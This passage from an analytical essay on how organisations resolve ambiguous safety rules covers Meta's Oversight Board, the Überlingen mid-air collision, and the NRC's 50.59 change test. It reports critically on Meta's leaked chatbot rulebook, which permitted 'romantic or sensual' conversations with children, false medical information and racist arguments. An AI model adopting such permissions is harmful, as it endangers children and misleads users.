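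The drawback of this arrangement is that a binding ruling settles an unclear rule for one post only. Under the bylaws, Meta will only be "informed by" the board's decisions when it refines its policies elsewhere. If the board finds that a vague phrase does not cover a certain cartoon, Meta has to restore the cartoon but can leave the phrase unchanged, and its moderators will then face the same doubt about the next cartoon. Unlike the head of safeguards in the Friday release example, who could settle what "monitoring" meant for every later release, the board cannot settle what Meta's rules mean for later posts.

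### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, a crowd broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes from the election President Donald Trump had lost. During the riot Trump posted a video in which he told the crowd to go home but also said "We love you. You're very special". In a second post he referred to "great patriots". Facebook removed both and blocked Trump from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely and for at least the next two weeks". It referred the case to the board on 21 January, the day after Trump left office, and also asked for advice on suspending political leaders in general.

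The Oversight Board ruled in May, in *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR*. It found that both posts severely violated Facebook's rules against praising people engaged in violence. It also upheld the decision to restrict the account, given the continuing risk of violence.

The problem was that the suspension had no set length. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove the content, suspend the account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Its content policies did not mention indefinite suspensions, and it had set no criteria for ending this one. The company argued that the events were unprecedented and that it should keep "operational flexibility", including the option of a permanent ban. A statement submitted on Trump's behalf included a complaint about an "ad hoc rule" on peaceful transfers of power that had not existed before the riot. The board rejected Trump's defence of the posts but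 made a similar objection to the penalty, which it said Facebook had made up for the occasion.

Facebook asked the board whether the indefinite ban was right. The board declined to choose a penalty for the company, writing that "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case. It gave Facebook six months to decide on a penalty that reflected the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm, and was consistent with clear rules for severe violations.

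The board had good reasons not to set a penalty itself. A penalty it invented would have had no more basis in published rules than the one Facebook invented. Setting one would also have taught the company that it could improvise in a crisis and leave the board to take the blame. But Facebook had referred the case to get an answer, and the board sent the most contentious question back. The board could have reasoned that without a valid penalty the account had to be restored. Instead, while Facebook reconsidered, Trump remained suspended under the penalty that the board had found improper.

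Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, announced the company's answer on 4 June 2021, well within the six months. Facebook had written a scale of fixed suspensions, from one month to two years, for public figures who break its rules during civil unrest or continuing violence. It gave Trump the maximum, counted from 7 January. After two years, it would consult experts on whether the risk to public safety had receded, and could extend the suspension for another fixed period if it had not. Meta restored the accounts in early 2023.

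The new rule closely followed the board's advice to review the risk before any such suspension ended. For later cases, it provided a scale of penalties that people could read in advance, where there had been none. In Trump's case, Facebook wrote the scale after the event and chose his penalty at the same time. Whether a risk has "receded" is a matter of judgement, but Facebook now had to make that judgement by a known date.

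The board also recommended, more broadly, that Facebook publish a policy for crises in which its regular processes would not prevent imminent harm, including a duty to review any exceptional measure within a fixed time. Meta created its Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022. According to the board's five-year report, the protocol takes effect when a situation meets preset criteria and gives staff more tools for quick decisions. Meta had to improvise in January 2021, but it now has written criteria for when to use emergency measures. The board has since asked it to activate the protocol more readily.

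The case also showed how much the board depends on Meta for facts. The board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven entirely and two in part. The unanswered questions included how the design of the news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether political officeholders had contacted Facebook about the suspension. Under the bylaws, Meta can refuse a request if it determines that the board does not reasonably need the information, a decision a court would normally make for itself.

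### Who pays and who appoints

Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already put in. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists commitments of $130 million at the launch in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years. Meta also selects the trustees. According to Lawfare, Facebook originally chose six individual trustees, and a trust company, Brown Brothers Harriman, was the corporate trustee.

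Meta chose the board's first co-chairs, then selected the other initial members jointly with them. Now the board votes on new candidates, and the individual trustees, who also manage the company that employs the board's staff, appoint or reject them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decides cases.

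These rules protect members from punishment for a particular ruling, but they offer less protection if Meta loses interest in the board altogether. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. The sources also said that Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly and had been referring fewer cases. In May, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* carried an announcement by co-chair Paolo Carozza that the company had secured the board's operations through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases. Quartz (2026) added, citing Engadget, that Meta had transferred only half of the reduced sum for 2028 while talks about the board's future continued. A board that has to negotiate its next budget with the company it judges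 has a reason to be careful, even if no member ever changes a vote because of it.

Meta cannot abolish the board's powers on its own. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board. Meta may amend the bylaws covering its own duties, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members to take away an authority they already have. By comparison, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only a right to be consulted when the company amends its safety policy. Meta can, however, rewrite its rules about posts whenever it likes.

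### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

The board decides very few cases. It had ruled on 74 by the time it had made 242 recommendations. In the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, a ruling listed in June 2026 is numbered 21 for that year. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of items every quarter, and Meta removes less than 0.1 per cent of them by mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Even a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean tens of millions of mistaken removals a quarter. The board can therefore affect most users only through changes to rules and systems, and its advice on those is not binding.

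The board's five-year report states that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. Meta's own figure is 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, but this includes recommendations for which it has committed only to "exploring the feasibility of implementing" them. The board's percentage is therefore the more informative measure of how often Meta takes its advice.

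The headline figure is still the board's assessment of its own influence. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that a committee of board members tracks implementation using public and internal data from Meta, and that Meta has to supply proof before the board accepts that it has carried out a recommendation. The figure does not separate full from partial implementation. It also gives equal weight to publishing a definition and to rebuilding a review system, though a company will find the first easier to accept.

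The board has achieved more with some of its non-binding advice than it could have by ordering Meta to restore posts one at a time. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word always praised them. The word led to more removals than any other. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the board pointed out that the word has many uses and called for an end to automatic removal. After Meta had adopted most of the proposals, the board's data team found that, among posts with more than 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent.

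### What Meta keeps out of the board's reach

The bylaws exclude private messages, spam, Marketplace listings and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger from the board's review. For users' appeals, they define content as material that users create, such as posts, photos, videos and comments, but Meta may refer other kinds of content to the board. Meta has widened the board's remit from removed posts to posts left up and, in 2026, to disabled accounts. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports the first ruling on disabled accounts, made on 4 June, in which the board asked for a fair appeals process and more consistent treatment.

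In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its US programme of fact-checking by outside organisations. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Meta did not need the board's approval because these were changes of policy. The changes also affected later rulings, because the board judges posts largely by Meta's own rules and has less to enforce when Meta relaxes them.

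The board criticised the changes in April 2025. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that it asked Meta to examine whether they would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis, and to publish an assessment of Community Notes every six months. It also asked Meta to study the risks of the new hateful-conduct rules for LGBT people and to remove the word "transgenderism" from them. Meta replied "Assessing Feasibility" to these last two requests on 20 June 2025, within the 60 days. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated on 7 August 2026, still lists that answer. The deadline requires Meta only to respond, not to decide, so a request can stay open indefinitely.

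Meta later asked the board for an advisory opinion on which factors to consider in expanding Community Notes beyond the United States (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). The request did not cover whether Meta should have dropped the fact-checkers, but the board gave its view on that anyway. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) quotes the board's warning that the notes "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checking. In the first six months, users in the United States had published about 900 notes, while professional fact-checkers had labelled roughly 35 million posts in the European Union. These figures show a large difference in scale, but they cover different populations and do not measure accuracy.

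### Rulings and advice on AI

The board has dealt with AI mainly through cases about what people post. In 2025 it decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement, and in 2026 it overturned Meta's decision on an AI-generated sexualised video. Its earlier advice had helped persuade Meta to put "AI info" labels on images, video and audio made or altered with AI. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items but clicked the labels on only 6 million to learn more.

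On 8 May 2026, Meta responded to a set of recommendations about AI-generated content. It refused to create a separate rule for such content. It partly accepted a recommendation to attach origin information to the output of its own AI tools, and it was "assessing" whether to use its strongest warning labels much more often on deceptive content.

The last of these requests came up again in September, when the board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitate real people. PetaPixel's *Meta’s Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) describes one in which a Scottish councillor appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped local women. Meta had left the video up without an AI label because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it and it did not seem to interfere with an election. The board held that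 the video broke Meta's existing rule on hateful conduct because it attributed crimes to refugees as a group.

In this case the ruling and the advice concerned different problems. The board could have the councillor's video removed within a week because it contained hate speech. A deepfake of the same councillor making a false statement about bin collections might not break any such rule. Meta would need better deepfake policies to deal with that, and a majority of the board called the current ones "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". The board made nine recommendations, including wider use of "high risk" labels, less distribution for deceptive content and stiffer penalties for accounts that keep sharing it. Meta had 60 days to reply but did not have to accept any of them.

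The board has also sought work with AI companies, but Meta had not moved that plan forward by May, according to Quartz. The board therefore cannot review what Meta's own chatbots say to people unless Meta refers a case or asks for an opinion.

### A chatbot rulebook that many people approved

Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, the document recorded the approval of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. The news agency Reuters obtained the document and published its findings in August 2025.

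Under one rule, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The next sentence, which *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* also quotes, prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. Other passages allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, saying they were an error and did not fit its broader policies.

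Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, this one was clear. Somebody had deliberately chosen where to draw the line, but the company would not defend that choice in public. According to Meta, the rule also conflicted with other company policies, and several departments had approved it without resolving the conflict.

The reports do not describe how the approval worked, but such a passage could get past many signatories. A lawyer may check whether a rule exposes the company to lawsuits, an engineer whether a model can follow it, and a policy specialist how politicians will react. Because the document is so long, each may read only some chapters closely and assume that somebody else has read the rest. They could then all approve the document without anyone specifically approving the sentence about children.

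Suppose each careful reader has a 30 per cent chance of missing a bad passage. If five people read it independently, all five will miss it about once in 400 times ($0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$). But if four of them skip the chapter because they trust the fifth, the chance of missing it is still 30 per cent, even though the cover page has five names on it. The list of names may even do harm, because a sixth person uneasy about the passage will hesitate to question what so many senior colleagues have accepted.

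Alternatively, all the approvers may have read the passage and thought it acceptable. In that case, the problem was their shared assumptions, and more signatures from the same company would not have helped. Senator Edward Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to the company that the passage's inclusion was "inexplicable".

Reuters succeeded where the approval process had failed by asking Meta about particular sentences, which someone at the company then had to defend or withdraw. The Oversight Board's procedure has a similar effect because its members consider one post at a time and must publish their reasons. Meta could have had the same scrutiny before it adopted the rulebook by asking the Board for an advisory opinion on how chatbots should talk to children. It could also have named one owner for the chapter within the company and required that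 person to justify each example of permitted conduct in writing.

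## The Überlingen collision: two conflicting instructions and no ruling on which comes first

Pilots in flight cannot stop work until someone settles an unclear safety rule, as organisations often can, so somebody has to decide in advance which of two conflicting instructions they should obey. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner collided with a cargo jet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. A controller had begun telling the airliner's crew to descend seven seconds before an automatic system in their cockpit issued a command to climb. International rules did not clearly rank the two instructions.

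### How TCAS keeps two aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence in case they fail. Equipment in each aircraft sends radio signals to others nearby, and a computer works out from the replies where they are and when they will be closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, gives the warning times at cruising height. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. About 35 seconds before it, they receive a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend.

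If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their commands, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should react within five seconds and reach a rate of 1,500 feet a minute. From then on, the vertical gap grows by 3,000 feet a minute. But if one crew descends on a TCAS command and the other descends at the same rate on a controller's instruction, the gap does not grow. In 2002 TCAS did not transmit its commands to the ground, so controllers knew of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

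### From the controller's instruction to the collision

The airliner was a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other aircraft was a DHL Boeing 757 flying from Bergamo to Brussels, carrying only its two pilots, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Both were at 36,000 feet, on tracks that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both and noticed the danger late. The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

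| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS commands its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb; the commander replies, "He is guiding us down" |
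| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is ahead to the right, but it is ahead to the left |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
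| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev's crew to climb faster; the copilot again draws attention to it |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's commander was an instructor in the right-hand seat. The copilot who twice pointed out the TCAS command sat behind the other pilots and had no official function on the flight. The BFU could not establish why the commander preferred the controller's instruction, but suggested that he may have had great confidence in controllers, reservations about TCAS, or too little familiarity with the system to know that the other crew had probably received the opposite command. The BFU also assumed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if they had not already begun to descend when the command to climb came.

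In principle, TCAS could have reversed its commands and sent the Boeing up and the Tupolev down. Its designers had restricted reversals because frequent ones would make crews distrust the system. One condition was that the aircraft that had been lower was already more than 100 feet above the other. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its commands.

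### What the rules and manuals required

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, had spread its provisions on TCAS across several documents. The BFU compared them with national rules, the manufacturer's guide and the airlines' manuals.

| Document | Response to a TCAS command | Conflict with a controller |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, the rules of the air | Pilots must take whatever action "will best avert collision", which may be a TCAS manoeuvre | No ranking |
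| ICAO Annex 10, mainly technical specifications | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction | No ranking |
| ICAO's PANS-OPS, procedures for pilots | TCAS is "intended to assist"; pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" | Pilots who deviate from an instruction must notify the controller and return to it afterwards |
| ICAO's PANS-ATM, procedures for controllers | Pilots report the manoeuvre | Controllers must not redirect an aircraft after such a report |
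| German aeronautical publication | Pilots should comply unless they see the traffic and judge that no manoeuvre is needed; they should never do the opposite | Controllers should not contradict a command that a pilot has reported |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must comply unless they invoke emergency authority | Pilots must not delay, yet TCAS is "a backup" to air traffic control |
| Tupolev operations manual | Pilots may not do the opposite, but the prescribed response to "climb" is headed as a recommendation | Lookout and controllers' instructions are the "most important tool"; TCAS is additional |
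| Boeing operator's manuals | Pilots must act immediately and never do the opposite | Pilots return to the controller's clearance afterwards |

The Tupolev's manual also contained a conflict. Its crew could not both follow the controller's instruction to descend and obey the manual's ban on manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The manual gave the ground proximity warning priority over TCAS if the two sounded together, but it had no such rule for controllers' instructions. Still, the ban on opposite manoeuvres was clear, and the crew broke it. The BFU acknowledged this but also found that neither the operator's rules nor ICAO's documents gave clear directions for a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

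In October 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had issued guidance on TCAS training that contained the missing ruling. They advised that if a controller's instruction conflicted with a resolution advisory (RA), "the pilot should follow the RA". But the guidance had no legal force for either airline, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to the group. The Boeing's operator had based its training on American guidance, which was also clear but not binding on it, and its crew did what TCAS required.

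The two crews thus acted on different understandings of the same system. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* traces such differences to ICAO's ambiguity, which national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted differently. These differences are especially dangerous with TCAS because its commands work in pairs. Even a uniform rule to obey the controller might have saved these aircraft. The controller had not told the Boeing's crew to change height, so they would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above where the collision happened.

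It would have been a poor general rule, though. TCAS issues a command only when the controller's separation of the aircraft has failed or is about to fail. Its information was also fresher, because its computer recalculated the danger every second, while the radar picture in Zurich was up to 12 seconds old. The BFU accepted that a pilot should have the final say in principle, but argued that in this situation a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

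### The near collision over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in much the same way. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing away from Tokyo, and Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250, was cruising at 37,000 feet. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that a trainee controller confused the flight numbers and told the 747, rather than the DC-10, to descend. Two or three seconds after that instruction ended, TCAS commanded the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's to descend.

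The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, but the 747's captain kept descending. The captain later explained that the descent had already begun and seemed the best way to avoid a collision, and that climbing with so little engine thrust might have caused a stall. The trainee's supervisor then told flight 957 to descend, but no such flight was in the area. In the last seconds the 747's crew steepened their descent and the DC-10's crew began to pull up. The 747 passed about 10 metres beneath the DC-10, by the captain's estimate. A hundred people on the 747 were injured, nine of them seriously.

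According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, a summary of the case, the commission found that none of ICAO's provisions, Japan's regulations or the company's manuals stated that pilots must comply with TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instruction. In Japan, as at Überlingen, the crew had already started to follow the controller's instruction when TCAS issued a conflicting one.

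The commission published an interim report on 22 June 2001 and addressed its proposals to Japan's own transport minister. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) lists three: a review of communication between pilots and controllers, better training for controllers, and a study of how pilots react to collision warnings. The commission's request to ICAO is in its final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, so it does not appear that ICAO had ignored a Japanese warning before the collision. The commission asked for two amendments to PANS-OPS, one stating explicitly that pilots must comply with a resolution advisory and that doing the opposite is dangerous, and one specifying when pilots should tell controllers that they are deviating from an instruction. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the Japanese investigators wanted TCAS commands to take precedence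 and noted the strong parallels with Überlingen.

By July 2002 ICAO had not settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The PANS-OPS text in the Japanese commission's report still left the choice to pilots' "best judgement", as did the text that the BFU found in force on the night of the collision. ICAO had reissued its procedures for controllers in November 2001 and kept the rule that controllers should not redirect an aircraft after its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre. That rule does not help if the pilot follows the controller and reports nothing.

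Japan was therefore partly responsible for the delay. The commission had known the essential facts since at least June 2001 and could have made its request to ICAO before finishing its investigation. The BFU sent its own recommendation on 1 October 2002, three months after the collision and 19 months before its final report. ICAO could also have noticed the conflict between its documents without being asked.

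### The rule of November 2003

The BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands, known as resolution advisories, "regardless of whether contrary ATC instruction is given" before, during or after the command. The only exception was when complying would be too dangerous. ICAO accepted the Japanese and German recommendations and amended its regulations in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. Since then, pilots have had to follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them to do something else.

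In May 2004, six months after the amendment, the BFU still called on ICAO to make its rules on collision avoidance "uniform, clear and unambiguous" in all the relevant documents. It proposed that pilots never manoeuvre opposite to a resolution advisory. It also wanted equipment to transmit TCAS commands to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not rely on a radio call from a busy crew.

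The new rule has not prevented every repetition. In June 2011 a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigators' findings reposted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), a controller's clearance had brought the aircraft dangerously close, and one crew obeyed TCAS at first but then followed the controller. A single case cannot show how often crews do this, but it shows that a clear ranking can fail when a controller is speaking to the crew at the same time.

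Training may matter as much as the wording of the rule. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised using TCAS in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator fitted with it. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so the crew also had little experience of using it. The Boeing's pilots had rehearsed TCAS commands in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before the accident. The BFU recommended that Russia include such exercises in its training.

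### Staffing, telephones and radar

The BFU named the unclear rules as one of three systemic causes of the collision. The other two were that the Swiss air navigation company had failed to keep all its workstations staffed at night and that its managers had for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested. The two immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS command.

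The second controller left the room about 20 minutes before the collision. The remaining controller had to work at two adjacent screens and on two radio frequencies, while also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, the controller considered the conflict solved and turned back to the Airbus.

Technicians' work on the radar system had disabled a visual alert that would have warned of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know the alert was off. The company's written conditions for working a sector alone required it to be working. The main telephone lines had also been disconnected for the work, and the backup was faulty. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus and paid less attention to the other two aircraft.

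Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were responsible for neighbouring airspace, received an alert more than two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU defended their decision, reasoning that a warning would have confused everyone involved and very probably would not have prevented the collision. The rule still had an obvious gap, since it did not cover cases where the responsible controller could not be contacted.

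To preserve the required separation, the Zurich controller needed to instruct the Tupolev's crew by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did. TCAS would then never have issued a command, and the ambiguity in ICAO's documents would not have mattered that night. This is a good reason to put much of the blame on the controller's employer, which FlightGlobal describes as the most widely criticised party in the report.

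But TCAS is meant to prevent collisions when controllers make such mistakes. Despite the failures in Zurich, the aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed it. A clear ICAO rule would have made the Tupolev's crew more likely to obey, but would not have guaranteed it. The controller had told them to descend seven seconds before TCAS told them to climb, and he then insisted on the descent. Their commander had also had no simulator practice with TCAS.

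## Nuclear power: a written test for which decisions must go to the regulator

Engineers at a nuclear power station can often plan a change for months, so they have time to consult the regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets a written test for when they must. A station may change its equipment or procedures on its own authority unless the change meets any of eight criteria, in which case the NRC has to approve it first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies who decides whether it covers a model when this is unclear, but it has no comparable test for when staff must ask for that decision.

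### Screening, evaluation and licence amendment

The operator applies the criteria by comparing a proposed change with the station's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and gives the calculated consequences of a range of accidents. The NRC relied on this report when it granted the licence, and the operator must keep it up to date.

Engineers first screen the proposal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a modification counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New carpet in an office affects none of these, so they can screen it out. A different type of emergency pump almost certainly needs a full evaluation.

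In the evaluation, the engineers answer a question for each of the eight criteria and write down their reasons. If any answer is "yes", the operator must apply for a licence amendment. Even if every answer is "no", the operator must apply if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence.

The operator may not put the change into effect until the NRC has granted the amendment. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC notice that introduced the current criteria, explains that an operator may install and test new equipment while it waits, provided that those steps don't need approval themselves. If the NRC then refuses the amendment, the operator has to modify the equipment or do without it.

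If all eight answers are "no", the operator can go ahead. It must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the agency may not hear of a change until long after it is made. A mistaken screening is harder to discover than a mistaken evaluation, because the reporting duty covers only modifications that count as changes, and an operator that has wrongly screened one out will not report it.

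### A worked example

Suppose a station wants to replace part of the ventilation that protects its control-room operators from radioactive air after an accident. The new equipment is easier to maintain but lets in slightly more outside air. The dose figures below come from an example in the 1999 notice, and the other details are invented.

| Would the change... | Answer for the new ventilation |
|---|---|
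| make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent? | No, because this ventilation cannot start a reactor accident |
| make a failure of important equipment more than minimally more likely? | No, because the new parts meet the same design standards |
| more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report? | Yes, because the operators' dose after a loss of coolant rises from 4 to 4.5 rem |
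| more than minimally increase the dose from a failure of important equipment? | No, because a failed fan would let in no more radioactive air than before |
| make a new type of accident possible? | No |
| make possible an equipment failure with a result the report does not cover? | No, because the new parts fail in the same ways as the old ones |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding? | No, because the ventilation does not affect these barriers |
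| depart from the report's methods of calculation? | No, because the engineers calculated both doses in the same way |

The new ventilation would keep the operators' dose within the legal limit of 5 rem (a rem is a unit of radiation dose), but the station still needs approval because the increase in dose is more than minimal. The NRC treats an increase as minimal only if it is no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the limit. Here, a tenth of the margin is $0.1 \times (5 - 4) = 0.1$ rem, and the planned increase is 0.5 rem.

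The engineers could redesign the system to keep the increase within 0.1 rem and then proceed on their own authority. The eighth criterion is meant to stop them from reaching that figure just by calculating the dose in a more favourable way. They need approval to use a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that use. They also need approval to change part of the existing method, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same.

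The test is weaker against a series of small changes, because each one moves the starting point for the next. Seven unrelated changes that each used the full allowance would use up just over half of the original margin ($1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$). The operators' dose would then be about 4.52 rem, slightly more than after the single change that required approval, without the NRC having approved any of the seven.

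### The "unreviewed safety question"

The rule dates from 1962, and the NRC's predecessor revised its criteria in 1968. For the next three decades, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved such a question if the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment failure "may be increased", if a new type of accident or failure "may be created", or if the change reduced the "margin of safety" behind a technical specification.

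Taken literally, the first of these conditions covered almost everything. An engineer who replaces one make of valve with another can rarely rule out that the new valve is very slightly more likely to stick. The third condition was unclear because no regulation defined "margin of safety".

Operators therefore worked from a more practical reading. The industry published its own guide, NSAC-125, in 1989, and its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, submitted an updated version, NEI 96-07, in 1997. NEI 96-07 advised that engineers need not count a change in probability as an increase if it was too small or uncertain for anyone to reasonably conclude that it was real.

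The NRC's staff thought the process in the 1989 guide was generally sound, but they could not endorse the guide because parts of it were inconsistent with the rule. The agency did not reject it either, so for years operators could follow a published interpretation that the regulator knew partly conflicted with the rule. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), which proposed the new criteria, acknowledged that differing interpretations had contributed to disputed inspection and enforcement findings. It also warned that too strict a reading would waste effort on trivial changes, while too loose a reading could let safety margins erode without review.

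The term "unreviewed safety question" also sounds like an admission that something is dangerous, although it meant only that the NRC had to review the change first. The agency dropped the term in 1999 to avoid this confusion. An engineer can more easily write "this needs an amendment" than "this raises a safety question", particularly if a manager is waiting for the job to finish.

The NRC first tried to solve the problem by explaining the existing rule. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, asked the commissioners for permission to seek public comment on guidance clarifying what the staff expected where industry practice differed. The draft came out in May 1997 and met strong opposition. The agency concluded that guidance could settle some disagreements, but others required a change to the rule.

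### Refuelling at Millstone

By then a dispute in Connecticut had shown how far a plant's practice could depart from its licence. Operators shut down a reactor every year or two to replace part of its fuel. At Unit 1 of the Millstone station, the normal procedure was to move about a third of the fuel into a deep pool of water, where it continued to give off heat. In the 1990s George Galatis, a senior engineer, realised that the station was routinely moving the entire core of 580 fuel assemblies, and was doing so before the fuel had cooled for the required 250 hours. The pool's cooling system might then have had to remove more heat than the safety analysis assumed, and Galatis feared that the water could boil.

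The written test is supposed to catch practices that depart from the assumptions of the safety analysis. In this case, a petition from Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, brought the matter to public review. According to the NRC (1996), the petitioners alleged that the owner, Northeast Utilities, had "knowingly, willingly, and flagrantly" violated the licence for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments through false statements. They urged the agency to refuse a new amendment on refuelling. The NRC held a public meeting near the station in November 1995. Its investigators examined whether the company had done wrong, and its inspector general investigated the fuel-pool issues.

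Most American plants moved the whole core, and the NRC considered that doing so could benefit safety. But the agency's survey of the country's 110 plants found that 15, at nine sites, might not have kept to their licence commitments when they did it. Their operators then updated the licence documents or promised to do so before the next refuelling. The survey suggests that Millstone was an extreme case of a wider problem. It does not show that all 15 plants were unsafe or that their engineers had misapplied the test, since some may never have applied it because they did not think of the practice as a change.

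All three of Northeast Utilities' Millstone reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996, and Unit 1 never restarted. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine for violations at the station, at that time the largest in the agency's history. In 1998 Unit 2 still had no fuel in its reactor, and the restart plan under way included checks on whether management could identify and resolve problems. The long shutdown probably cost the company far more than the fine, or than an amendment would have.

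Amendments are slow, however. The NRC's *Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 3*, the letter approving full-core unloading at the newest reactor, also raised the pool's normal temperature limit during planned refuelling from 140 to 150 °F (60 to about 66 °C). The operator had applied in January 1999 and was still sending more information in August 2000. A wait of more than 18 months gives engineers a strong incentive to decide that a change doesn't need approval.

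### "More than a minimal increase"

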